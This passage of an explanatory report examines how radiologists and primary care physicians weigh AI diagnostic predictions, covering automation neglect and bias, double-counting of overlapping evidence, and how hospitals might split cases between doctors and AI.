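A low d might mean that radiologists rely less on what they know once they can see the AI's prediction. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an INSEAD working paper, gives some support to this idea. In its experiment, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical history. Without AI, the more valuable the history was in a case, the more it brought them toward a fully informed benchmark. This relationship reversed when they also saw the AI's predictions.

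If that is right, part of the missing benefit comes from radiologists making poorer use of the patient's history, not from how they weigh the AI. The updating equation can't separate the two, because it applies the same d to everything in the radiologist's own signal. Agarwal and colleagues found that the average benefit of clinical history was about the same with and without AI. The two results are compatible if AI makes the history more useful in some cases and less useful in others.

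There is also reason to interpret d cautiously, because it is 1.07 for the wider group of findings, which would mean radiologists became more confident in their own evidence when they saw the AI's prediction.

### How much accuracy the errors cost

For each of the three regions that correlation neglect creates, Agarwal and colleagues report how much AI assistance changed the average distance from the diagnostic standard and how much each pattern of updating would have changed it. Negative numbers are improvements. The paper does not give the totals in the last row, which are sums of the effects weighted by each region's share of cases.

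| Region | Share of cases | Correct updating | Automation neglect alone | Both errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, too small | 25.1% | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 | +0.042 |
| Weighted total | 100% | −0.077 | −0.054 | +0.001 | +0.002 |

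The radiologists' average distance from the standard was about 0.22. Correct updating would have reduced it by 0.077, or about a third, but in practice it rose by 0.002.

The first and third regions each contribute about 0.028 to this loss. The middle region contributes a similar amount, 0.022, because it contains more than half of all cases, even though the AI has little to add there. A correct updater would have gained only 0.010 per case in the middle region, but the radiologists became less accurate by 0.032.

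Only the version of the model with both errors matches the direction of the observed effect in every region. It is much less accurate about the sizes, predicting about a fifth of the observed improvement in the first region and almost none of the harm in the middle one. Its prediction of the overall effect is nearly right because these two underestimates offset each other.

Noise in the reports may explain some of the difference. The researchers used the radiologist's unaided report to assign each case to a region. If a slip put that report far from the correct belief, the next one would tend to be closer even without AI. Such cases are likely to fall in the first region, where the correct change is large, so they would make the AI look more helpful there than it was. In the middle region, the unaided report is usually close to the correct belief, sometimes by luck, so a second report would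 tend to be farther from it.

### Why the loss can't be divided neatly between the errors

Reading across the bottom row gives one possible way to split the lost accuracy between the two errors. Automation neglect alone reduces the gain from 0.077 to 0.054, a loss of 0.023. Adding correlation neglect reduces it to slightly below zero. By this split, correlation neglect would account for about 70% of the loss.

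However, the two columns differ in their weights as well as in how they treat overlap. The column for automation neglect alone uses b = 0.53 and d = 1.02, while the column for both errors uses b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Some of the apparent harm from correlation neglect therefore comes from halving the weight on the AI. Isolating the effect of overlap would require the same weights in both columns, for example by applying b = 0.26 to the correct update term.

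The split also depends on the estimation method. Empirical likelihood gives b = −0.01 for the version with automation neglect alone. A radiologist with that weight ignores the AI almost completely, so automation neglect by itself would eliminate nearly all of the gain and leave little for correlation neglect to explain. The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which error matters more.

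The total of 0.077 includes a benefit that has nothing to do with AI. The correct-updating benchmark predicts how often a finding is present given a radiologist's report, so it also corrects the radiologists' tendency to report probabilities that are too high. For readings of the X-ray alone, recalibrating the reports reduces the average distance from the standard from 0.226 to 0.187, a fall of 0.039, or about half of 0.077. The two figures come from different calculations, so the proportion is only rough, but a hospital might obtain a good part of the gain by correcting its radiologists' probabilities without showing them an AI. The average effect of AI assistance on the recalibrated reports is still zero.

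Distance from the standard is also a poor measure of the benefit to patients. The main findings are present in only about 15% of cases, so someone who always reported 0% would have an average distance of about 0.15. Correct updating gives about the same distance, but that person would miss every finding. To learn how much the errors harm patients, researchers have to count the wrong decisions and weigh missed findings against false alarms.

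## Whether other doctors make the same errors

The estimates for radiologists come from one AI and one set of X-rays, and they depend on a benchmark that the researchers had to estimate. Huang and colleagues mostly avoided this last problem by telling doctors how accurate each signal was. In late 2025 they surveyed 372 primary care physicians from 346 Danish clinics about urinary tract infections. Antibiotics help when bacteria cause the symptoms, but several other conditions have similar symptoms and don't respond to antibiotics. A laboratory culture can show whether bacteria are the cause, but it takes two to four days, and the physician usually has to decide on treatment before then.

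### A signal of known strength

Each physician read six short descriptions of fictional patients (vignettes). The patients were women aged 22 to 35, with symptoms ranging from an occasional burning sensation to severe discomfort. The physician estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

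The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups. One group saw results from a urine dipstick, a quick test that these doctors use routinely. The other saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the culture result from the patient's medical records and dipstick. Both groups read that their signal was positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of patients without one.

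A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, and a negative result has one of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. Someone who updates correctly doubles the odds after a positive result and divides them by three after a negative one, whether the test is labeled "AI" or "dipstick". The researchers don't need true diagnoses to calculate this benchmark. Each physician's first answer is also a direct measure of what they believed just before seeing the signal.

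The benchmark is exact only if the AI tool's result is independent of the vignette, given whether the patient has an infection. The tool's records could include diagnoses and prescriptions that the physician also saw in the vignette. But the physicians' estimates of infection should depend mainly on symptoms, which the tool did not use, so any overlap is probably small.

### Less weight on the same evidence

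Physicians who saw a dipstick result changed their probability estimate by 18.5 percentage points on average. With the AI label, the average change was 7.6 points (41%) smaller.

Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly reacted to the AI. Huang and colleagues classify physicians as non-adopters if they moved by less than three points in at least four of the six vignettes. In the AI group, 34% were non-adopters, compared with 7% of the dipstick group.

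The researchers also estimated Grether's regression, with separate weights for positive and negative results:

| Signal | Weight on own belief (d) | Weight on a positive result (b) | Weight on a negative result (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipstick | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| AI | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| AI, adopters only | 0.82 | 1.26 | 0.77 |

The AI group as a whole showed automation neglect (b below d) only after negative results. After positive results, its doctors gave the AI and their own belief equal weight. The adopters gave positive AI results more weight than their own belief, which is automation bias. So the same doctors can make opposite errors depending on whether the AI's result is positive or negative.

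For a physician who starts at 50%, the correct belief is 67% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one. The estimated weights imply 68% and 23% with the dipstick, but 65% and 35% with the AI. From this starting point, the physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI, they moved the odds by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally strong evidence.

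Huang and colleagues attribute this to medical training. Doctors learn that a negative result from a sensitive test, and from the dipstick in particular, is good evidence against a disease. They have no such rule for a new AI tool, and apparently did not work one out from reading its accuracy figures.

The dipstick comparison helps rule out another explanation, that people generally under-react to strong evidence, as Augenblick and colleagues found. The dipstick's negative results were just as strong as the AI's, but physicians gave them slightly more than full weight.

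Physicians might also discount a reassuring result from an unfamiliar tool because they fear missing an infection. Huang and colleagues consider this less likely, since that fear alone would not make the shifts after positive and negative results equal, though they could be equal by coincidence. The shifts were also nearly equal among adopters, but adopters are part of the same group, so this is not independent evidence.

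The adopters' weights should also be read with caution because the researchers selected these physicians for responding to the AI, which tends to raise the estimated weights. The selection removed about a third of the AI group but few physicians from the dipstick group, so comparing the two sets of adopters exaggerates how strongly a typical physician responds to the AI.

### Who ignored the AI

Non-adopters, the doctors who ignored the AI, were more likely to work in clinics that relied heavily on phone consultations and less likely to work in clinics that often used microscopes for diagnosis. They did not differ detectably from adopters in age, sex, familiarity with generative AI or the quality of their antibiotic prescribing.

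Before showing physicians any statements about how the tool worked, the researchers asked them what had influenced their use of it. Those who mentioned its accuracy, or that it used more data than they had, were more likely to be adopters, while those who distrusted the tool or found it opaque were less likely.

Nobody mentioned legal liability, and Huang and colleagues point out that malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark, which compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors. Fear of liability therefore probably doesn't explain the Danish results, but it could affect radiologists in countries where patients often sue.

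An average weight can hide the difference between physicians who ignore an AI and those who use it. If a third of physicians had a b of zero and the rest a b of one, the average would be 0.67, a weight none of them had. Training everyone to respond a little more would suit neither group. Non-adopters would need a reason to use the tool, while the Danish adopters would need to learn how much more a negative result should count.

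### The redundant signal

In the second part of the experiment, physicians read three more vignettes and saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. The two results always agreed. About half of the physicians learned that the AI had not used the dipstick result, so the two were separate evidence. The others learned that the AI's prediction already included it, and a reminder appeared in every vignette.

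For physicians who had seen the AI in the first part, the AI had the same accuracy as before and the dipstick was slightly worse, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 when positive. If the two results are independent, two positives should multiply the odds by 2 × 1.4, or 2.8. If the AI's prediction already reflects all the information in the dipstick result, the dipstick adds nothing and the correct factor is 2. Physicians from the original dipstick group saw more accurate signals, and the corresponding factors were 6 and 3.

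If the physicians had updated correctly, their average change would have been 7.3 points smaller when the results overlapped. The actual difference was 0.2 points, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 3 points. This is strong evidence that the physicians failed to allow for the overlap.

Physicians under-reacted to independent evidence, with estimated weights of 0.76 for positive results and 0.57 for negative ones. When the evidence overlapped, the weights were 1.28 and 0.91. Failing to discount the dipstick therefore offset some of their general caution, and after two negative results they moved by nearly the correct amount.

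Equal responses could also mean that physicians paid little attention to how the two results were related, without consciously counting anything twice. Their prescribing gives more direct evidence of double-counting. The researchers compared decisions about patients with identical mild symptoms, first when physicians saw only an AI result and later when they saw an equally accurate AI result and the redundant dipstick result. When the results were positive, adding the dipstick raised prescribing from 8% to about 16%.

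This last comparison uses only 130 decisions by 80 physicians, and the vignettes with two results always came later, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. Some physicians might also have thought they could read a dipstick better than the AI, but fewer than 30% said so, and excluding them did not change the main result on updating.

The Danish experiment supports the broader claim that doctors treat overlapping evidence as separate. It is less informative about the overlap in radiology, where a doctor and an AI respond to the same white patch. The Danish physicians could read how the two results on their screen were connected. Radiologists probably have a harder task, because they have to judge how much of the AI's prediction comes from something they have already noticed.

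### Effects on antibiotic prescribing

Among physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics, 40% changed their minds after a negative dipstick result. The share was 15 percentage points lower after a negative AI result of the same accuracy. Overall, physicians prescribed antibiotics in 14% of cases after a negative dipstick result and about 18% after a negative AI result, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). After positive results, prescribing did not differ detectably between the dipstick and the AI.

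Huang and colleagues suggest setting the AI's cut-off so that its positive and negative results are equally informative, because physicians already treat them that way. This would make the results easier to use, but it could miss more infections than a cut-off chosen by weighing the harm from each kind of error. Another option is to show only the AI's combined prediction, so that physicians can't count the dipstick result twice, but more than three quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick separately.

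### What the vignettes leave out

The fictional patients have no true infection status, so the experiment can't show how many prescriptions were wrong or whether the AI would improve anyone's health. It also can't show how physicians would use a tool whose accuracy they had to discover. The physicians in the experiment may have doubted the stated accuracy of a product that did not exist, even though the researchers asked them to assume that it had clinical approval. If so, a low b could reflect reasonable doubt about the evidence.

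A written case also gives every physician the same few facts. In a clinic, a physician can ask more questions and may already know the patient. The experiment's value of d therefore describes how physicians treat an estimate they formed from a short text. They might be less willing to revise a judgement about someone they have examined.

Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that their experiment reflects real practice. Physicians who prescribed more often in the vignettes tended to work in clinics that prescribed more often to comparable patients, and the participating clinics resembled Danish clinics in general. But the physicians saw the tool only a few times and received no feedback, so the experiment measures their first reaction to it.

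### Years of use in a hospital

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracks the use of an AI tool that an American health system introduced at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, displays an orange alert and highlights the suspicious region.

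In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings. The rate fell to 12% by the second year and then stabilised. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of its negative findings throughout. At first sight, this looks like automation neglect that fades with experience.

But rejecting a flag is a mistake only if the patient has a clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that AI systems of this kind detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 have a clot. Such an AI would flag 88 of them, along with 126 of the 900 patients without a clot. A radiologist who made no mistakes would reject all 126 false alarms, or 59% of the 214 flags. One who rejected only 12% of the flags would accept at least 100 false alarms.

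The hospital's system may be much better than this. If it cleared 99% of healthy patients and still detected 88% of clots, it would raise only 9 false alarms, and a perfect radiologist would reject about 9% of its flags. A 12% rejection rate could therefore mean that radiologists trust the AI too much or that they use it almost perfectly, depending on how accurate the AI is. Researchers would need an independent diagnosis for each scan to tell which.

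Rejection rates don't identify b either, because the researchers can't observe what a radiologist would have believed without the alert. Two radiologists can both accept a flag and write the same report for different reasons. One may have seen an obvious clot and ignored the AI completely, so b is zero. The other may have seen nothing unusual at first and changed their mind because of the alert.

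The fall in disagreement from 30% to 12% has several possible explanations. Radiologists may have learned that the AI's flags were usually right, or they may have started deferring to it without checking carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The AI's developers also improved how it displayed its findings, and more sites started using it over time. These changes could reduce disagreement even if no radiologist changed how much weight they gave the AI.

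Later scans are only limited evidence of whether the first diagnosis was right. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan within 30 days, presumably often because something still worried their doctors. Where the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 54% of the second scans showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, but the clot may also have dissolved between scans.

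The researchers plan to use the staggered introduction of the AI to estimate its effect on diagnostic skill and patient health. The hospital data already show that doctors' agreement with an AI can change a lot after it is introduced, so it is risky to assume that weights from a short experiment will stay the same.

### When the AI misses a cancer

Other researchers report the opposite problem, over-reliance. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme to examine 60 mammograms without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

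The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes its conclusion that the results are consistent with automation bias. The fall is large, and it matters for the patients whose cancers the AI misses. But as with the chest X-rays, harm in cases where the AI was wrong doesn't by itself show that the doctors updated incorrectly.

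Suppose a reader correctly estimates that each of 1,000 women has a 10% chance of cancer. The AI marks something suspicious for 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without. A missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary recalls for further tests, so the reader should recall any woman whose probability of cancer is above 5%.

| Group | With cancer | Without | Correct probability | Best decision |
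|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women, no AI | 100 | 900 | 10% | Recall |
| AI marks something | 90 | 90 | 50% | Recall |
| AI marks nothing | 10 | 810 | 1.2% | No recall |

The reader recalls everyone without AI, but correctly stops recalling the 820 women in the last row when AI is available. This misses 10 cancers but spares 810 healthy women further tests, and the total harm falls from 900 unnecessary recalls to the equivalent of 280. If a researcher then tests this reader only on the 10 cancers that the AI missed, sensitivity falls from 100% without AI to zero with it, even though the reader has updated perfectly.

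Automation bias would mean that the readers' sensitivity fell by more than correct updating requires. To measure that, researchers would need paired probabilities like those from the chest X-ray experiment. They would also need to know how common cancer is among all similar women for whom the AI marks nothing, since readers can't tell the women with missed cancers from the healthy women.

The test set makes this especially difficult because the researchers deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong, 28 of the 60. The AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%) and correctly cleared 6 of 20 healthy women (30%), so a negative AI result was slightly more common among the women who had cancer. Someone who knew this would have given the AI almost no weight. Readers who expected it to perform as it normally does would have been misled even if their reasoning was correct.

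In the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The share would have fallen if the readers had simply obeyed the AI. One possible reason for the rise is that the AI gives each mark a score up to 100, and a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had AI marks with scores of 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without AI, but only two did with it.

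Readers became less likely to recall the patient in both groups of AI errors. They may have become more cautious about recalling women in general. Since the readings with AI always came second, the design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from other changes between the two rounds.

Eye-tracking suggests a further cause. For the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes paused on 0.44 points per second with AI, slightly fewer than the 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. If readers do search less, their own signal gets worse, which is a different problem from giving the AI's signal too much weight. The updating model can't distinguish the two in this setting because it treats the reader's own signal as fixed.

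AI can also help overall even when its errors do harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers examined mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. Their average AUC was higher with AI than without it.

### Earned trust and experience

An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) produced even larger effects. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram was after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

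Part of this is what we should expect from people who learn correctly. Someone who initially considered every accuracy rate equally likely, and recognised that the AI's first ten suggestions were right, would put the chance of the next one being right at 11/12, or 92%. The actual rate over the next 40 was 70%, so the experimenters had given the radiologists good reason to trust the system too much.

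The smaller fall among experienced radiologists doesn't show that they use different weights, since their own signals are probably stronger. Suppose the AI wrongly suggests disease in a healthy patient, and its suggestion has a likelihood ratio of 9. A skilled radiologist who starts at a 2% probability of disease moves to 16%, while a less skilled one who starts at 20% moves to 69%. Both update correctly, but only the less skilled one is likely to make a mistake.

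The same applies to *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, down from 19 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. They may have given the AI little weight, or they may have seen clearly that there was no aneurysm.

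None of this shows that automation bias is rare. The falls in accuracy may well be larger than correct updating would produce, but the experiments don't measure that excess, so their results can't be compared directly with the radiologists' estimated b of 0.26.

### Which radiologists benefit

In the hospital study, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to reject a positive finding, while experience was not clearly related to agreement. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists moved their cursor over the AI's alerts. Those who did so for about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of its positive findings, while those who rarely did so and those who did so most often each accepted 81%. Low agreement may therefore come from ignoring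 the AI or from checking it closely.

The chest X-ray experiment measures individual weights better, because it recorded probabilities with and without AI. But each radiologist with paired readings contributed only about 170 pairs on average, so some of the spread in Agarwal and colleagues' individual estimates must be noise. The true weights probably differ less than the estimates do.

Noise also complicates the finding that 48% of radiologists became more accurate with AI. If the AI had no effect on anyone, about half of them would still appear to improve by chance. A hospital therefore can't use the figure to decide which radiologists should see AI predictions, or to tell whether the same people would benefit next time. For that, researchers need to find a trait, measured on separate cases, that predicts who will gain.

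Yu and colleagues looked for such traits in 2024 and found that accuracy without AI did not consistently predict the benefit. Later work adds a second trait, *calibration*, meaning how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average is well calibrated in this sense if she is right 90% of the time, and overconfident if she is right only 80% of the time.

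Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026), in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested how accuracy and calibration were related to the benefit from AI among members of the public who judged whether people in photographs were over 21. Less accurate participants benefited more. Among participants with similar accuracy, those with better calibration benefited more.

Martin applied the same idea to all 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. Like Yu and colleagues, he measured the traits and the improvement on separate patients. He then estimated how much the gain from AI changed when a trait increased by one standard deviation, a typical difference between radiologists:

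| Traits in the regression | Higher accuracy | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.34 points (p = 0.052) | |
| Both | −0.69 points (p = 0.005) | +0.49 points (p = 0.026) |

The relationship with accuracy doubles when the regression controls for calibration, because the more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated. Their accuracy left them less room to improve, but their calibration made them better able to use the AI, and these effects partly cancelled out. This may help explain why Yu and colleagues found no consistent relationship when they looked only at unaided performance.

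The estimates imply a gain of about 1.7 points for a radiologist who is one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above in calibration, and a loss of about 0.7 points for one who is above average in accuracy and below in calibration by the same amounts. These differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points.

The result for accuracy is more robust than the one for calibration. Better calibration went with larger gains in every check that kept Martin's main measure of calibration, but the relationship was often too weak to distinguish from chance. It was too weak when he used only readings with clinical history (p = 0.24) or only the design in which radiologists read every patient under all four conditions (p = 0.30). It was also too weak when he used a more detailed measure, which compares confidence with accuracy separately at different levels of confidence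 (p = 0.24).

These are also associations, so they don't show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would increase the benefit. Overconfidence could still limit the gain from AI even if every radiologist gave its evidence the same weight. Martin counts a diagnosis as changed only when the probability crosses 50%. With b = 0.26 and d = 1, a radiologist who wrongly reports a 60% chance of disease will fall below 50% if the AI's evidence against disease is about 5 to 1, but one who wrongly reports 95% would need evidence of more than 80,000 to 1.

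## Assigning whole cases to the radiologist or the AI

A hospital can let the AI decide some cases alone and give others to a radiologist who never sees the prediction, instead of showing radiologists every prediction. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gained nothing on average from the predictions, so Agarwal and colleagues worked out which arrangement would be best for each case.

### The assignment problem

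The AI processes every image first, at almost no cost. The hospital then looks only at the AI's prediction and chooses between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and *assisted reading*, in which a radiologist sees the prediction. It picks the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × decision loss + cost of human time

Here m is the dollar cost of one false negative. *Decision loss* is the expected cost of wrong decisions, measured in false negatives as in the earlier examples.

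If radiologists updated correctly, the hospital would have no reason to hide the AI's prediction from them. Seeing it could only improve their decisions, and in the experiment it hardly changed how long a reading took. The hospital would have radiologists read cases with the prediction wherever their contribution was worth the expense, and leave the other cases to the AI. A radiologist alone can be the best choice only because radiologists make mistakes when they use the AI.

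### Where the numbers come from

The follow-up threshold of one third in the earlier examples comes from the radiologists' recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues used a logistic regression to find the reported probability at which each radiologist was as likely to recommend follow-up as not.

For the two main findings, the median estimate was that a false positive is 0.49 times as bad as a false negative. Radiologists differed a lot, with the middle half of the estimates running from 0.27 to 1.26, which corresponds to thresholds from 21% to 56%. More than a quarter of the estimates imply that a false positive is worse than a false negative.

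These ratios describe how radiologists behaved in the experiment and may not match the harm to patients. The instructions included the caveat that one doctor doesn't usually make both the diagnosis and the treatment decision. The radiologists also reported probabilities that were too high. If only 20% of the patients a radiologist rates at 33% have the finding, the true ratio is 0.25, and a missed finding counts four times as much as a false alarm.

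The researchers valued human time at $10 per patient, roughly what they paid the teleradiology companies. The results were similar when they instead used $3.60 per minute of reading time.

To estimate decision loss, the researchers first averaged each patient's loss under each option across the radiologists who had read the image that way. They then smoothed these averages over the AI's predictions. For example, the estimate for a prediction of 30% comes from a line fitted to patients with similar predictions, with the closest ones given the most weight. Smoothing is necessary because there were only 324 patients, but it helps little above 80%, because very few patients had predictions that high.

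Nobody knows the right value of m, so the researchers solved the problem for a wide range of values.

### An example with invented losses

Suppose the AI reports a 30% chance of airspace opacity for each of 100 patients, and 16 of them have it. The numbers in this example are invented. A false alarm counts half as much as a missed finding, and the AI alone recommends no follow-up for any patient.

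| Who decides | Missed findings | False alarms | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Radiologist alone | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Radiologist with AI | 5 | 16 | 13 |

Having a radiologist read all 100 images costs $1,000. The next table shows the total cost for the group.

| Cost of a false negative | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,600 | $2,100 | $2,300 |
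| $200 | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,600 |
| $1,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 |

Using an unassisted radiologist instead of the AI lowers the loss by 5 and costs $1,000, which is worthwhile if a false negative costs more than $200. Assisted reading is never the best option here, because it costs as much as unassisted reading and leads to a higher loss. Even a tiny difference in loss decides between these two options, whatever a false negative costs.

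If the same radiologists updated correctly, they might miss 4 findings and raise 4 false alarms, for a loss of 6. Assisted reading would then beat the AI alone whenever a false negative cost more than $100, and it would always beat the unaided radiologist.

### Results for airspace opacity

In the experiment, an unassisted radiologist took 2.8 minutes per patient and had a decision loss of about 12.4 per 100 cases. Recommending follow-up for nobody would give a loss of about 16, because about 16% of the patients had an airspace opacity by the specialists' standard.

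The assignment with the lowest decision loss improves on the unassisted radiologist and saves $4.90 per case in human time. A reading costs $10, so radiologists do not read roughly 49% of the cases.

How many cases go to radiologists depends on the cost of a false negative. Below about $100, the AI decides almost every case. At $100, $10 readings pay for themselves only if they prevent at least 10 false negatives per 100 cases. Few readings can achieve this, because even following up nobody has a loss of only 16.

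When the cost of a false negative is high, radiologists read 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI handles the other 49% alone however high that cost rises, because its estimated loss in those cases is no higher than that of radiologists with or without its prediction. This fits the earlier results, in which the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists who saw its prediction when it was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate than unaided radiologists when it was uncertain.

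If radiologists updated correctly on the AI's predictions, most cases would go to a radiologist with AI assistance when the cost of a false negative is high. At $10,000 per false negative, 21% of cases would still go to the AI alone, because a radiologist who used the prediction correctly would make the same decision as the AI, and the reading would only add cost.

The exact shares are uncertain, and Agarwal and colleagues give no margins of error for them. A planner who picks the lowest of three estimated losses will sometimes pick an option that looked best by chance, which exaggerates the gain. They found similar results for cardiomediastinal abnormality but did not repeat the analysis with other diagnostic standards. The AI ranked much lower when judged against the participants' consensus, so a hospital that trusted that consensus might give the AI fewer cases.

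### A second analysis of the same data

In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) chose among the same three options for the 159 radiologists in the experiment's first design. Their model also used the X-ray image to assign cases. They trained it on 259 X-rays and tested it on the other 65.

The researchers measured error as the distance between the final probability and the standard, and expressed the cost of a human reading in the same units. If the hospital had to use the same option for every case, assisted reading was best when human time was free, and the AI alone was best once a reading cost 0.05 or more. Choosing case by case worked better, and with free human time it reduced the average error for airspace opacity from 0.229 to 0.205.

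This policy used a radiologist for 94% of the opacity cases when human time had no cost, far more than the 51% that Agarwal and colleagues found at high costs. The measure of error probably explains part of the gap, because the AI's probabilities were too high, which adds to its distance from the standard even when its decisions are right. The test set was also small. In both analyses, the AI should take more cases as the cost of human time rises. In Gao and colleagues' test, radiologists read only 8% of the opacity cases at a cost of 0.05 and none at 0.10.

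### What the belief model adds

The assignment for real radiologists is based directly on the experiment's decisions and reading times, so it would be the same if the log-odds equation were wrong or if nobody had estimated b and d. A hospital that only wants to divide up its cases could skip the model of updating.

A hospital can use the model to decide whether to train its radiologists instead of assigning whole cases to them or the AI. The comparison with correct updating shows that training could make assisted reading the best option for most cases, if a false negative is harmful enough.

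The model also gives a reason to correct correlation neglect first. Automation neglect alone can't make decisions worse when d equals one, so the hospital would then have no reason to hide predictions from its radiologists. The AI might still do better alone in some cases, because a radiologist who gives its prediction too little weight will sometimes overrule it when it should have decided the case.

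Nobody has shown that training can achieve this. Radiologists' behaviour may also change without training, as the falling disagreement in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' hospital data suggests. A hospital would therefore need to re-estimate the losses periodically.

Another option is for the radiologist to report a probability without seeing the AI's, and for software to combine the two into a final probability. The results for correct updating give a rough idea of what this could achieve, because the researchers built that benchmark from radiologists' unaided reports.

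Radiologists may change what they report once they know that software will adjust it. For example, a radiologist who believes the probability is 40%, but expects the software to lower it, might report 70% to make sure the patient gets follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues raise the possibility of such strategic reporting but leave it for later research.

### One finding at a time

The analysis assigns each finding separately, but a radiologist usually reports on the whole image. If the AI can assess a patient's airspace opacity but a radiologist must assess the heart, the hospital still pays for the radiologist's reading. If the AI could take 49% of cases for each of two unrelated findings, only about 24% of patients would need no radiologist.

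The real saving would be even smaller, because the AI gave an overall prediction for only two of the eight broad categories of findings in the experiment's interface. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say their approach best suits cases where the treating doctor has one particular finding in mind.

Assigning cases this way could still improve accuracy even if it saved no time. If a radiologist has to look at the image anyway, assessing one more finding takes almost no extra time, which affects the assignment in the same way as giving false negatives a very high weight. The AI would still decide about 49% of the opacity cases, now only because it is expected to be at least as accurate as the radiologist. But the radiologist would have to accept the AI's answer on one part of an image they had just examined, which may be hard to enforce.

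The analysis also assumes that radiologists read their assigned cases the same way they read a random mix of patients in the experiment. In practice, they would learn that the AI had already taken the easy cases, and might start each reading with a different idea of how likely disease is.

### The argument for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for dividing the work in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, describes their three models:

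- **AI first:** The AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- **Doctor first:** The radiologist reads the image, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest.

Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* describes a proposal to allocate cases between radiologists and AI. Its supporters argue that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so mixing the two judgements invites both automation neglect and automation bias. They say separate roles would remove many opportunities for these errors. Case allocation could mean letting the AI rule out normal images or sending cases to different readers according to risk or complexity.

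The chest X-ray experiment supports case allocation much more directly than the other two models, which divide the tasks within a case. It didn't test whether radiologists do better after reading an AI's summary of the patient's records. Such a summary could introduce errors, for instance by leaving out a symptom. The editorial says that AI must handle context much better before hospitals can widely use the AI-first model.

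Rajpurkar and Topol also want pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patients' later outcomes. Such pilots are important because the assignment results were calculated from past cases, and no hospital in the study divided its work this way. Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest in the field, as Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* identifies him as a co-founder of a radiology AI company.

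### The argument for assisted reading

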